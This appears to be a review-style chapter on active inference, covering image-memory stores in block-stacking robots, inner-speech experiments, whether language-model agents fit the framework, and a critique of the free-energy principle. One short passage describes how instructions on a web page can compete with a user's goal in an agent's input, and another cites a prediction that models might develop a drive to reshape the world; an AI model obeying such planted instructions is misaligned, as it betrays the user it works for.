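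Slow recurrent units, such as those in PV-RNN's higher layers, hold information in a similar way. *Predictive processing as a scalable computational principle for embodied multitask intelligence* describes a robot network with an executive module above its sensory modules. As the robot repositioned a mannequin, the executive module's latent states changed markedly at the boundaries between subtasks, such as when the robot began to reach. A state that changes mainly at such boundaries can represent the subtask in progress.

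Learning to predict can also produce memory, because the next observation often depends on something no longer visible. *Predictive Learning Enables Neural Networks to Learn Complex Working Memory Tasks* (2022) trained recurrent networks to predict upcoming stimuli while also learning matching tasks that required working memory. The networks learned to predict first, by encoding information across time, and this helped them learn the memory tasks.

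A recurrent network can also hold information in an attractor, a pattern of activity to which the network returns after a small disturbance. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (Spisak and Friston, 2025) sets out mathematically how such networks can arise from the free-energy principle. This supports the view that inference and memory belong together, but it concerns how such a network can arise in principle, whereas a robot has to remember particular things.

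All these forms of memory work best for things the model already represents. An agent whose hidden states are "left" and "right" can remember which side a face appeared on, but not the face itself. A 64×64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and a recurrent network can compress it into a few hundred only by using regularities it has learned from other images.

### Jung and colleagues' background memory

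The block-stacking robot's image memory, which Jung and colleagues call the background memory, is an image the same size as the camera image. Masks control how the network uses this memory. Each mask is a grid with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the network computes new masks at every step.

The network first blends its blurred prediction of the whole scene, p, with its sharp prediction of the attention window's contents, c. The write mask, m_w, sets the proportions, and the result is called the write image, w:

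w = (1 − m_w) × p + m_w × c

The foreground mask, m_f, then determines how much of each pixel in the final prediction, v, comes from the write image and how much from the memory, b:

v = (1 − m_f) × b + m_f × w

The background mask, m_b, determines how much of the memory the network overwrites:

new b = (1 − m_b) × b + m_b × w

The network also receives the part of the memory it has just shown, (1 − m_f) × b, as input at the next step.

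Suppose the gripper passes in front of the green cube. The masks for a pixel on the cube should then take roughly these values:

| Event | Foreground mask | Background mask | Pixel in the prediction | Pixel in the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper covers the cube | 1 | 0 | Gripper | Green |
| Gripper moves away | 0 | 0 | Green | Green |
| Arm has carried the cube away | 1 | 1 | Table | Table |

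The network's output can therefore differ from what it holds in memory. The background mask has to stay very close to 0 while the gripper is in the way. If it were 0.05 for 20 steps, only 36% of the original green would remain.

The equation for the memory has the same form as the rule for a slow recurrent unit, with the mask in place of 1/τ, so a mask value of 0.05 corresponds to a time constant of 20. It also resembles the update of the thermometer estimate, with the background mask as the gain. Storing an image and maintaining a belief therefore use very similar arithmetic. But the background memory has a separate rate for every pixel, which the network can change at every step. The network also learns whatever mask values make its predictions more accurate, rather than deriving them from an estimate of reliability, as a Bayesian observer would.

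After training, the background memory showed the layout of the blocks and left out the arm, although nobody had labelled either. The network could have learned this because the green cube reappears in the training recordings when the arm moves aside. If the network has overwritten the cube in its memory, its prediction is then wrong, and the error propagates back through time and lowers the background mask at the steps when the arm was in the way. The stored image changed mainly when the robot had finished placing a block, so it formed a series of snapshots of the growing stack.

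### What happened without the store

To test whether the store mattered, Jung and colleagues built a version of the network without it. In one example, the robot picked up the blue cube and its arm covered the green one. When the arm moved on, the green cube did not reappear in the predicted images. The network generated an imaginary blue cube where the real one had originally been, and the predicted arm picked up this cube for the second stacking movement. The predicted joint angles matched the recording in the first half of the plan but not in the second, and the plan missed its goal.

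Across the 45 tests, the network with the store predicted both images and movements better than the version without it. The version without the store still made plausible-looking movements, but the deterministic version did not.

The network without the background memory still had some memory, because its recurrent layers consist of long short-term memory (LSTM) cells, units with learned gates that control what they keep. Its integration network alone has 512 of them. These cells apparently kept track of the general course of the task (pick up, stack, pick up again) but lost track of which cube was where. The experiment therefore shows that this recurrent network, trained on 300 recordings, could not replace an image store. A larger network, or one trained on more recordings, might have done better.

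The background memory also cannot update the position of a hidden object. If someone pushed the green cube aside while the arm covered it, the prediction would still show the cube in its old place. An agent with a transition table for moving objects could update its belief about the cube's position without seeing it. None of the objects in these experiments moved on their own.

### A second store for the block in the gripper

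The background memory stores images of stationary objects. When the robot lifts a cube, the recurrent network has to generate the cube's image itself, and it has learned only the colours in its training recordings. In *Emergence of Content-Agnostic Information Processing by a Robot Using Active Inference*, Queißer, Jung and colleagues (2021) showed that this can change unfamiliar colours in the robot's plans. An orange cube looked right on the table but gradually turned red once the predicted arm had grasped it. The movements were still reasonable because the arm approached the cubes in the right order. In another plan, a peach-coloured cube turned green, and the predicted arm built the tower in the right place but stacked the cubes in the wrong order.

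Queisser's (2023) report on the grant that funded this research, *Self-Organized Multi-Level Working Memories Facilitate Predictive Coding Based Action Panning*, attributes the problem to attractors. Recurrent networks tend to revert to patterns they have already learned, so they turn unfamiliar objects into familiar ones.

Queißer and colleagues therefore added a second store, which holds an image of the attention window. They also changed the window to show the whole scene, with the attended part enlarged and the rest compressed into 40×40 pixels. This replaced the earlier network's two streams with one.

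The network can shift and scale the image in the second store along each axis, which takes four numbers per step. Shifting an image two pixels to the right gives every pixel the value that was two places to its left, and the operation is the same for an orange cube as for a green one. The recurrent network has to learn only how far to shift and how much to scale, for example that the image of a cube should grow as the cube approaches the camera.

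Let s be the second store, T(s) its shifted and scaled image, and n the recurrent network's own prediction of the window's contents. Leaving out one further mask, which restricts copying to parts of the first store that have recently changed, the equations are

new s = m₂ × T(s) + (1 − m₂) × (the window's view of the first store, five steps earlier)

a = m_n × n + (1 − m_n) × T(s)

where a is the final prediction for the window. If the mask m₂ is 1, the network keeps its image and moves it. If m₂ is 0, it copies a new image from the first store. The mask m_n determines how much of the prediction comes from the recurrent network and how much from the second store. As before, the network pastes the window's contents into the scene and uses the first store for everything that stands still.

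The cube's image begins to fade from the first store as the gripper takes hold of the cube, so the network copies the image from five steps earlier, a little under two seconds, when it was still intact. In preliminary studies, Queißer and colleagues found this delay crucial for the network to learn to transfer images between the stores.

#### A late penalty

Adding a second store did not guarantee that the network would use it. The recurrent network can learn to draw red, green and blue cubes directly, and Queißer and colleagues note that this may produce smaller errors on the training recordings than moving a stored image. They therefore added a penalty for large values of m_n, which discourages drawing the window's contents with the recurrent network.

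Queißer and colleagues set the penalty to zero for the first 3,750 passes through the training data so that the first store could develop undisturbed. They then increased the penalty's weight steadily, on a schedule that would have reached 4 after another 1,250 passes. The weight was 2.4 when they compared the networks after 4,500 passes.

#### How the network used the two stores

Queißer and colleagues tracked the two stores during a plan to put a green cube on a blue one and an orange cube on top. Around step 24, as the predicted arm began to move the green cube, the cube's image passed from the first store to the second. Over the next 16 steps, the network shifted and scaled this image to match the movement. At step 40, the arm released the cube and the image returned to the first store. The orange cube's image went through the same sequence between about steps 72 and 88, although orange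 did not appear in the training recordings. Queißer and colleagues call this content-agnostic information processing, because the network handles an image the same way whatever it shows.

#### The comparison with one store and none

Queißer and colleagues compared networks with zero, one and two image stores. They tested the networks on 45 recordings like those of Jung and colleagues, and on the same recordings with the red, green and blue channels randomly swapped, which gave the cubes new colours.

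| Network | Familiar colours | New colours |
|---|---|---|
| No store | Largest errors | Largest errors |
| One store | About as good as two stores | Clearly worse than two stores |
| Two stores | About as good as one store | Smallest errors |

The second store helped where Queißer and colleagues had predicted, and the extra complexity did no harm with familiar colours. But the new colours are a mild test, because swapping channels rearranges the three colour values at each pixel and leaves the shapes, shadows and positions unchanged.

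The differences between the networks were also small in absolute terms. During training, the average joint errors ranged from roughly 1.4 to 2.8 degrees and the image errors from roughly 0.010 to 0.020.

A further simulated experiment tested the networks on new textures. They learned from 250 recordings of an arm moving one object to a marked place, with blocks that were red, green, blue or covered in one of two patterns. In the 80 tests, the blocks could be cyan, yellow or pink, or have crosses or triangles on them. The camera was closer, so a block covered about 12×12 pixels and its pattern was visible.

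| Error | One store | Two stores |
|---|---|---|
| Planning cost | 0.0244 | 0.0174 |
| Images (mean squared error) | 0.0048 | 0.0040 |
| Joint angles (mean squared error, degrees²) | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The differences in planning cost and image error were statistically significant, but the difference in joint angles was not. With only one store, patterns changed into different ones as the predicted arm moved the block. The second store therefore clearly improved the network's pictures of unfamiliar textures, but had no clear effect on the planned movements.

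#### On a real robot

When Queißer and colleagues ran plans on the physical arm in a preliminary study, no task succeeded more than 50% of the time. They blame the low resolution of the images, because a one-pixel error in the predicted size of a cube can misplace the gripper by up to the cube's full width. Small joint errors matter too, since a shoulder joint that is off by 1.4 degrees makes a gripper 60 centimetres away miss by about 1.5 centimetres.

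As with GLean's different settings, a low average error does not ensure that the gripper closes on the block. The comparison between the three networks therefore shows which one simulates the task best, but not how often each would stack real cubes.

### Removing a store from the language robot

The network of Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, which plans from sentences, has both stores. In the study that tested its attention window, they also trained versions with only one store. The table gives the prediction errors for new object positions and, after the slash, for new combinations of words.

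| Network | Image error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|
| Both stores and window | 0.0196 / 0.0249 | 0.0110 / 0.0117 |
| First store and window | 0.0407 / 0.0543 | 0.0136 / 0.0158 |
| Second store and window | 0.0391 / 0.0506 | 0.0149 / 0.0155 |
| No stores and no window | 0.0734 / 0.0960 | 0.0198 / 0.0238 |

Removing either store roughly doubled the image error and raised the joint error by a quarter to a third. Removing both stores and the window raised the image error almost fourfold and as much as doubled the joint error. No version removed both stores but kept the window, so the table doesn't show how far the window could make up for having no image memory.

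In Queißer and colleagues' block-stacking tests with familiar colours, one store did about as well as two. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also used familiar colours, but their network did much worse without the second store. Their robot had more to learn, including how to move a block in four directions. Drawing a moving block from memory may reduce the recurrent network's workload more when the network has to cover many cases, though they did not test this.

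The network mostly failed with new sentences by confusing colours or actions, for example by performing the requested action on the wrong cube. Its predicted movements were still coherent in these cases. Better memory did not remove this problem, because a store for images cannot correct a mistake about what the sentence means.

### Several slots and inner speech

Queißer and Tani later applied the idea of separate stores to sequences instead of images, in a paper on working memory and self-directed inner speech that appeared online in December 2025. According to *AI learns better when it talks to itself*, an account of the study by their institute, OIST, the networks had to reproduce patterns and reverse their order. Those with several memory slots, which hold pieces of information temporarily, generalised better on these tasks.

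Slots could help, for example, in reversing a pattern of four symbols. If each place can hold any of four symbols, there are 256 patterns, and a network that treated each one as a separate case would have to learn 256 reversals. A network with four slots can store one symbol in each and then read the slots in the order 4, 3, 2, 1. The same procedure works for every pattern, just as the same shift works for a stored image of any colour.

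According to Cohen's *AI systems learn better when trained with inner speech like humans*, Queißer and Tani combined several memory modules with a stacked recurrent network that had one layer for language and three for movement. Each trial presented a pattern over time and then a goal in language. The network learned by minimising free energy and carried out the tasks by active inference.

Queißer and Tani also trained some networks to produce words to themselves during a task, which they call self-mumbling. The training data specified how many times the network should do this, and in one task the words introduced the idea of counting. Networks with both slots and self-mumbling performed better, especially when they had to handle several tasks or many steps. *Self-Organized Multi-Level Working Memories Facilitate Predictive Coding Based Action Panning* had earlier reported better results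 on repetition and counting tasks with certain kinds of memory connections.

A slot does not provide a way to count, for example. To repeat a pattern three times, a network needs the pattern and a record of how many repetitions it has finished. If it produces a word after each repetition, the latest word can serve as that record, so the network no longer has to keep the count in its hidden units alone. This may be why inner speech helps most in long tasks. Queißer takes the result to show that learning depends on the interactions built into training as well as on the network's architecture. The researchers put the words into the training data, so the network did not invent this memory aid itself.

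### How much came from learning

The designers and the training process contributed different parts of each ability.

| Ability | Supplied by the designers | Learned by reducing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering a hidden cube | An image that persists until a mask overwrites it | Where and when to overwrite |
| Moving a cube of a new colour | A second store, the shift and scale operations, the five-step delay and the late penalty | When to copy the image, how far to move it and when to return it |
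| Repeating and reversing patterns | The memory slots and the words used for counting | How to use the slots and words in each task |

Minimising free energy partly explains the first ability. The equations of the background memory contain no terms for arms or cubes, so the network learned from the recordings that cubes persist behind an arm. But persistence itself is built into the wiring, since a pixel in the memory does not change while its background mask is 0. When Jung and colleagues removed this memory and trained the network on the same recordings with the same cost function, it forgot the green cube.

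The ability to handle new colours owes much more to the wiring. The version with one store minimised a similar cost and still turned orange cubes red. Even with the second store, Queißer and colleagues added a penalty because drawing familiar cubes directly might reduce the prediction error more than using the store would. They did not report a version without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the network would have learned to use the second store without it. Queisser also writes in an account of the grant that the shift and scale operations were predefined, and leaves networks that learn their own transformations to future work.

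In the block-stacking networks, free energy is also little more than prediction error, because the complexity term has a tiny weight and covers only the initial state. A network that had the same stores but was trained only to predict images and joint angles would probably learn to use the stores in much the same way.

Queißer and colleagues reply on behalf of the free-energy principle that separating an object's appearance from its movement is a factorisation of the generative model, in which the two are independent. They compare this separation to the brain's "what" and "where" pathways and argue that it makes inference much more efficient. On this view, the wiring is part of the model that minimises free energy, and evolution could have supplied it. They also cite neuroscientific evidence that people may use separate visual memories for objects and for scenes, and that storing an image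 and manipulating it are separate processes. But they acknowledge that their memory stores are simplified and that much about how the brain maintains memories remains unknown.

In principle, free energy could also select the wiring, because its complexity term could favour a model in which one rule moves every object over a model with separate knowledge of each colour. But the complexity term in these networks does not measure this difference, and the researchers chose the memory stores by hand, guided by neuroscience and preliminary studies. When memory is a lasting belief, an agent with a slowly changing state remembers the cue through ordinary inference, but someone still has to include that state in the model or give the agent a way to learn it.

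A direct test would be to let an agent add or remove memory stores according to their effect on free energy, and see whether it ends up with separate memories for scenes and moving objects. The game-playing agent AXIOM already expands its models in a similar way, but the assumption that games consist of objects is built in.

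## Whether the account covers agents built on language models

The agents in the experiments so far run on small networks or probability tables that researchers prepared for one kind of task. Most artificial agents in use in 2026 run on a large language model, a transformer that developers first train to predict the next token in a text. A surrounding program gives the model a request, carries out the actions it writes, such as a web search or a command, and adds the results to its input. Such a system both predicts and acts, but researchers disagree about whether that makes it an active inference agent. They rely mostly on argument, and the few experiments are small.

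### A model that learns without acting

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and two co-authors accept that brains and language models both rely on generative models, but argue that they acquire those models differently. An organism has to keep itself alive, so its model must predict and control what it will sense when it acts. Each action also tests the model. A child who expects a full cup to be light learns otherwise by lifting it, whereas a language model learns about cups from what people have written. Pezzulo and colleagues consider this testing essential to genuine understanding.

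This describes most training on text well, but it does not show that a passive learner must be bad at predicting the results of actions. Jung and colleagues' block-stacking network also learned from recordings made by another program, yet it could plan. However, those recordings paired every arm movement with the image that followed, while text describes actions only in words and often leaves out the result.

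### A loop that closes slowly

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, treat language models as atypical active inference agents. On their view, training corresponds to perception, and text is the sensory input. They compare this input to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. A listener with no other source of information would find fantasy worlds as real as current events. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see some hallucinations (false information presented as fact) as the expected result of predicting text with so little context.

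The model's output corresponds to action. People publish it, follow the plans in it, pick up ideas from it or feed it to other software, and some of the consequences end up in the text on which developers train later models. The loop from action back to perception therefore exists, but in 2023 it was weak and took about a year, the time between one generation of a model and the next. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the difference from living things is one of degree and may mostly disappear. They foresee three ways of tightening the loop, from loosest to tightest:

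1. Developers train the next model on web text that includes the present model's output.
2. They fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
3. They update the model continuously on its own output and users' responses.

Each step shortens the delay, preserves more of the earlier model's weights and makes the model's own interactions a larger share of its training data.

An agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries again already has a fast feedback loop within a single task. Kulveit and colleagues count similar cases, such as live web search, as a minimal version of this loop because use does not change the model's weights. The next task starts without what the agent learned unless the program stores it or developers later train the model on the record.

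Kulveit and colleagues predict that a tighter feedback loop would make models more aware of themselves, just as someone who saw the world only through dozens of security cameras could find their own body on the screens by waving a hand. They also predict that models would develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody designed it. This second prediction needs more support, because ordinary next-token training rewards a model for predicting text that already exists, not for having made that text easier to predict. They do not describe a training signal that would reward this, and they offer no experiment.

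### Whether next-token prediction minimises free energy

The training loss for a token is its surprisal, −ln p(next token | earlier tokens). Free energy is surprisal plus a divergence over latent variables, but a standard transformer has no explicit latent variables, so its loss equals the free energy. Next-token training therefore minimises free energy, but so does any training that maximises the probability of the data without latent variables. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) notes that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind these agents, share predictive coding's objective of predicting the next input.

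Predictive coding networks and transformers differ more in what happens after training. Rao and Ballard's network and PV-RNN keep correcting their estimates for each new input. A transformer computes its prediction in one pass, which is why *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* classes it as a static mapping. If the prediction is wrong, the only correction comes from adding the actual token to the input for the next prediction.

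An autoregressive model, which predicts each word directly from earlier ones, can make the same predictions as Bayesian inference over a latent variable. Suppose half of all texts are about finance and half about nature. "Bank" makes up 4% of the words in finance texts and 1% in nature texts, and "loan" follows it 5% of the time in finance texts and never in nature texts. After "bank", a model with a latent variable for the topic raises the probability of finance from 0.5 to 0.8 and gives "loan" a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. An autoregressive model can learn directly that "loan" follows "bank" 4% of the time. The surprisal of "loan" is 3.2 nats for both models.

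In *Closing the box*, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2025) show this equivalence in general by summing over a model's hidden variables until only the observations remain. They add that the step cannot be reversed, because different models can give the same probabilities. In the example, "loan" would also have a probability of 0.04 if "bank" were equally common in both kinds of text and "loan" followed it 8% of the time in finance. On their view, transformers learn how past data predict new data but not the parameters of a generative model, so a researcher cannot put priors on those parameters or use them to compare hypotheses about hidden causes.

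### Hierarchy in transformers and in predictive coding

Text is hard to predict because the latest word does not contain all the relevant information from the words before it. PV-RNN and the models of Friston's group keep this context in higher levels that run more slowly. A transformer also has many layers, but none has to run more slowly than the others, and each can use all the earlier text.

Queißer, Oyama and Tani took up this contrast in *How deep will you go?* (2025). According to Parr and colleagues, they argue that a shallow system can reproduce some features of hierarchical processing if it has many separate factors that provide context for one another. Width may then matter as much as depth. For example, a wide model could represent the 40 instructions for Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' robot with two factors, colour and action, that have 13 values in total. Parr and colleagues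 find the argument convincing. It is also a concession from Tani's group, whose robots have long relied on layers with different time constants.

In *Dissociating model architectures from inference computations*, Sajid and Medrano (2025) ran a small experiment on the same question. They gave the language model Gemma-2B passages from *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and measured how the surprisal of each token changed as they supplied up to 250 tokens of earlier text. In one condition they added one token at a time, and in the other they doubled the length at each stage, as successive levels of a temporal hierarchy would. Going from 1 token to 128 takes 127 steps in the first condition and seven in the second, and the changes add up to the same total. The single-token steps were also highly redundant, with about 70 independent patterns out of a possible 250. Because Sajid and Medrano imposed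 the doubling themselves, the result shows that a hierarchy can summarise a transformer's predictions efficiently but does not show that the network computes them that way.

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How transformers learn structured data*, provide more direct evidence. They generated artificial sequences from tree-shaped hierarchies and trained ordinary transformers to fill in missing items or identify the root of the tree. The networks came close to belief propagation, the exact inference method for trees, and learned the levels of the hierarchy one after another during training. A transformer can therefore learn hierarchical inference without a built-in hierarchy of time scales. However, these networks had access to the whole sequence at once, while a language model has access only to the text so far.

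Comparisons with the brain are less conclusive. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* compared language models with the brain activity of 304 people listening to stories. The match was best when the researchers added predictions beyond the next word, and frontal areas predicted furthest ahead. This suggests that the brain's predictions span more time scales than next-word training requires. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery* questions whether prediction explains the match, because the middle layers of language models usually fit brain data best even though the last layers are better at predicting the next word. The similarity may instead come from features of language that are useful for many purposes.

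### Whether a goal in a prompt is a prior preference

Friston's discrete agent keeps its preferences in a table that new observations do not change. A language model processes a goal in its prompt like any other text. The request "find the cheapest flight" is evidence about what a good reply would contain. It is more like the optimality variable in control as inference than like Friston's table, because the model in effect infers what someone carrying out the request would write.

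The difference matters when the agent reads anything besides the user's request. A web page enters through the same input as the request, so an instruction on the page can compete with the user's goal, whereas nothing the maze rat sees can change its preference for treats. Kulveit and colleagues note that the model's own output also enters through this input. They compare this to a person who can't tell their own actions from outside influences, and suggest that developers separate the model's output from outside text more clearly.

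Training with human feedback comes closer to a prior preference because its effects carry over from one prompt to the next. But it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of the world, so the probability of a sentence reflects both what people tend to write and what the developers want the model to write. Similarly, a robot with a single prior uses it as both a guess and a target.

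Wilson, Albarracin, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose assessing whether an AI system is an agent by examining its beliefs and preferences separately. They demonstrate the method on a simulated rat in a maze with cheese, where both are explicit numbers. A language model has no such numbers, so a researcher would have to infer its beliefs and preferences from its internal activity or its behaviour, and the same behaviour may fit several combinations of the two.

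### Whether context is a working memory

A language model's context, the text it can take into account at one time, keeps a request available while the agent works. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2026) describe memory as forming a compressed representation from which an event can later be reconstructed. A context instead keeps every token, and the model works out again what they imply each time it makes a prediction. Like the image stores in Queißer and colleagues' robot, a context can preserve an unfamiliar item without turning it into a familiar one, so a model can repeat an invented name from earlier in the conversation.

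The belief in Parr and Friston's model of the delay task can fade, whereas a token in a language model's context stays unchanged until the program running the model removes it. In long tasks, the program may have the model write a summary or may keep its own record. The context serves as a working memory, but the agent's designers set its capacity and often decide what is removed.

### Adding a planner to a language model

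Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, use active inference as a rule for when an agent should seek more information, for example by asking the user or searching a document. If all answers are equally welcome, the agent should ask only when

expected information gain > λ × cost

where the cost may be the number of tokens and λ sets how much information each one must buy.

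Dutta and colleagues tested how well seven language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ask questions unaided in a form of Twenty Questions. Each model had to identify a hidden item in a table of 25 to 300 by asking for one attribute at a time. A yes-or-no question that splits 100 items evenly provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them 90 to 10 provides only 0.47. The models narrowed the possibilities steadily but asked more questions than the best possible strategy, which Dutta and colleagues computed by dynamic programming. An agent that maximises the information from one question at a time can also fall short of that strategy, so the result does not count against active inference in particular. The models also had no tools to store or filter the list, and newer models may do better.

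In a second test, a separate planning program chose which questions to ask before a language model wrote a product description. The user's preferred tone, length and format were hidden, and another program simulated truthful answers. Nine of 24 descriptions (37.5%) passed an automatic check with the planner, compared with one of 24 (4.2%) without any questions. Average token use rose from about 112 to 219.

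However, the planner had little to decide. It scored each question by multiplying the remaining uncertainty by a weight that the designers chose, then dividing by the cost.

| Question | Weight | Uncertainty (bits) | Cost (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, asked first | 1.0 | 1 | 24 | 0.042 |
| Length, asked second | 0.6 | 1 | 48 | 0.013 |
| Tone, asked third | 0.25 | 1 | 72 | 0.003 |

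In the best setting, the program stopped when the score was below 0.01 and could ask at most two questions. With these limits, it asks about format and then length in every task, because the answer about format gives no information about length. A fixed script would do the same. The designers also gave tone a low weight knowing that the check did not cover it. The experiment shows that asking two relevant questions helps, but it barely tests planning by expected free energy. Dutta and colleagues do not present active inference as a rival to reinforcement learning.

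### Feedback for agents in a maze

Beckenbauer, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrator*, report larger effects. Pairs of agents built on two small language models explored mazes, and a run succeeded if either agent found the exit in time. A program scored their behaviour and used the score to adjust their instructions, for example to encourage an agent to explore more. Another version added a coordinating model that reviewed the agents' progress and advised them. The table gives successful runs.

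| Version | GPT-4.1-nano, medium mazes | GPT-5-nano, medium mazes | GPT-4.1-nano, hard mazes | GPT-5-nano, hard mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 10 of 33 | 0 of 11 | not reported | not reported |
| Score | 26 of 36 | 20 of 25 | 22 of 26 | 23 of 36 |
| Score and coordinator | 25 of 25 | 20 of 24 | 23 of 32 | 23 of 30 |

The score made a large difference in the medium mazes. The coordinator's effect is less clear because, in the hard mazes, the success rate with it was lower for one model and higher for the other, and the confidence intervals overlap.

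Beckenbauer and colleagues call the score variational free energy, but they lacked the likelihoods needed to compute its accuracy term. They replaced that term with the average of five penalties, including ones for failed moves, backtracking and returning to dead ends, and combined this with a measure of how unpredictable the agents' messages were. The results therefore show that feedback about wasted moves helps small language models in mazes. Crediting active inference would require a control group that got the same feedback without the free-energy formula.

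### Fitting the framework to behaviour

Another approach is to ask whether active inference describes the choices of an unmodified language model. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had language models choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, and varied the options' names. Informative names made the models explore less and exploit more. Performance improved when the names matched the payoffs and fell severely when the names were misleading.

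Active inference could explain part of this as a strong prior belief. If a name makes an agent nearly sure which option is better, it expects to learn little from testing them. But a reinforcement learning agent with the same prior and an information bonus would also explore less. Austin and colleagues did not fit either model. Doing so would require using the same set of choices to estimate the language model's beliefs, its preferences and the weight it gives to information, then predicting what it does when the names or payoffs change.

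## How much the free-energy principle explains

Active inference can describe a rat in a maze, a robot arm or the choices of a language model. Its supporters trace this breadth to the free-energy principle, which concerns physical systems in general. As Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) state it in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, any "thing" that reaches a nonequilibrium steady state can be interpreted as performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference. A system in such a state keeps exchanging energy or matter with its surroundings, but the probability of finding it in each of its possible conditions stays the same. A healthy human body is roughly in this state, since it burns food all day and stays near 37 degrees.

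The free-energy principle could be true and still give an engineer very little help in building an agent, so its truth and its usefulness need separate arguments.

### Blankets and steady states

The formal argument sorts all the states involved into four groups. Internal states, μ, belong to the system and external states, η, to its surroundings. Between them lie sensory states, which internal states do not influence, and active states, which external states do not influence. The sensory and active states together form the blanket, b. It is a Markov blanket if internal and external states are independent of each other for any given b:

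p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

For a cell, the Markov blanket would be its membrane. An observer who knew the exact state of the membrane could learn nothing more about the fluid outside by examining the inside of the cell.

All these states, x, change at a rate f(x) plus random fluctuations. If p(x) is the steady-state probability and ℑ(x) = −ln p(x) is the surprisal, then

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(x)

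where ∇ℑ points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. The matrix Γ measures the strength of the fluctuations. Its part of the flow carries the system towards more probable states, which offsets the scattering effect of the fluctuations. The Q part, called solenoidal flow, moves the system between equally probable states, as a marble can circle the side of a bowl without rising or falling.

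Friston and colleagues first restrict Q so that changes in the internal and active states depend only on those states and the sensory states. Apart from the circling motion, the internal and active states then tend to reduce their own surprisal. Each blanket state also corresponds to an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. The average internal state can therefore represent that distribution, which works like a belief about the external states. When the blanket state changes, the average internal state and the belief it represents change too.

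A mercury thermometer roughly illustrates this. The room is external, the glass bulb is the blanket and the mercury is internal. With the numbers from the earlier example, when the bulb is at 26 degrees, the mercury averages 26 and the room averages 24. If the bulb cools to 23, the mercury averages 23 and the room 22. Each mercury level therefore corresponds to a best estimate of the room's temperature, although the mercury calculates nothing. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* takes a similar view of brains, in which an observer can interpret a brain's activity as if the brain implicitly had a generative model, although it does not contain one.

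In the physical argument, one starts with a system that persists and finds a model that describes it, whereas an agent's designer starts with a model and builds a system that minimises the model's free energy. Friston and colleagues call the physical argument on its own a theoretical exercise and find the engineering use more interesting.

### What the block-stacking robot owes to the principle

Jung and colleagues trained their block-stacking network to minimise

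image error + joint error + 0.00001 × KL[q(s₀) || p(s₀)]

Jung and colleagues note that this is the same as maximising the lower bound of a variational autoencoder, a network that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. Engineers need no theory of living things to use such networks to compress and generate images. The main difference here is the weight of the KL term, which is tiny instead of the standard 1.

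For the squared pixel error alone, this weight amounts to an assumption about noise. Suppose each recorded pixel value equals the network's prediction plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The negative log probability of the value is then its squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Multiplying the free energy by 2σ² gives

squared error + 2σ² KL

so a weight of 0.00001 corresponds to a variance of 0.000005, or a standard deviation of about 0.002. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and one brightness step in an ordinary digital image is about 0.008 on this scale. The cost therefore treats the predictions as accurate to less than a third of a step.

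This calculation assumes the program sums the errors over all pixels. If it averaged them over the 12,288 values in each image, the same weight would imply a variance of 0.06. The free-energy principle is compatible with either variance and gives no reason to prefer one.

If the errors are summed, a divergence of 100 nats would add only 0.001 to the loss, about as much as an error of 0.03 in one pixel value of one frame. A plan of 100 frames contains about 1.2 million such values, so the network learns almost entirely by reducing prediction errors.

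The error terms also differ from those of a textbook free energy. For every frame, the image error contains two squared errors, one for the final prediction and one for the blurred prediction of the whole scene. Both compare a prediction with the same recorded image, so each pixel counts twice, whereas the free energy of a single model would score each observation once. The network encodes each joint angle as ten numbers, and the joint error is a KL divergence between the predicted and recorded codes.

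Queißer and colleagues, who extended this network, concede that its training methods may look unconnected but argue that all of them can be understood as minimising variational free energy. This claim is weak because almost any cost can be rewritten in this form. Given a cost L, a model that assigns probabilities proportional to exp(−L) has L as its surprisal, up to a constant. For example, their penalty on drawing with the recurrent network could be read as a prior belief that the network should draw very little. But the penalty starts at zero and rises on a schedule during training, so this "belief" would depend on the stage of training and not on anything in the world.

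Much of what determines an agent's success lies outside the principle:

| Choice | Example | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Image memory in the block-stacking network | Without it, the network forgot the hidden green cube |
| Weight on the KL term | Three settings of GLean's meta-prior | Success rates of 51.5%, 86.0% and 60.5% |
| Training data | Recorded paths that fork left or right | Plans missed the goals midway between |
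| Goal | The maze rat's preference table | With 0.80 on "nothing", the rat would settle at the centre |

Every agent in the table, including those that fail, minimises some form of free energy. The principle mainly contributes a common vocabulary for describing these robots and the idea of using one kind of objective for perceiving, learning and acting.

Even this common vocabulary hides a difference. Like Matsumoto and colleagues, Queißer and colleagues use the name expected free energy for a cost without Friston's information gain. For an action a, it is

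G = −E_q(z)[ln p(X(a) | z)] + KL[q(z) || p(z)]

where X(a) is the preferred sensation, which depends on the action. The first term is low if the plan reaches the goal, and the second is the complexity, so the formula is in effect the ordinary free energy F with a goal in place of an observation. An agent that minimises it keeps its beliefs close to the prior and has no reason to seek evidence.

### Whether expected free energy follows from free energy

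Friston's group often justifies its own definition of expected free energy, G, by an argument from consistency. An agent has prior beliefs about which policies it will follow. If everything about the agent changes to minimise free energy, its only consistent belief is that it will choose policies that minimise free energy in the future. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* likewise derives planning from a prior over paths that minimise expected free energy.

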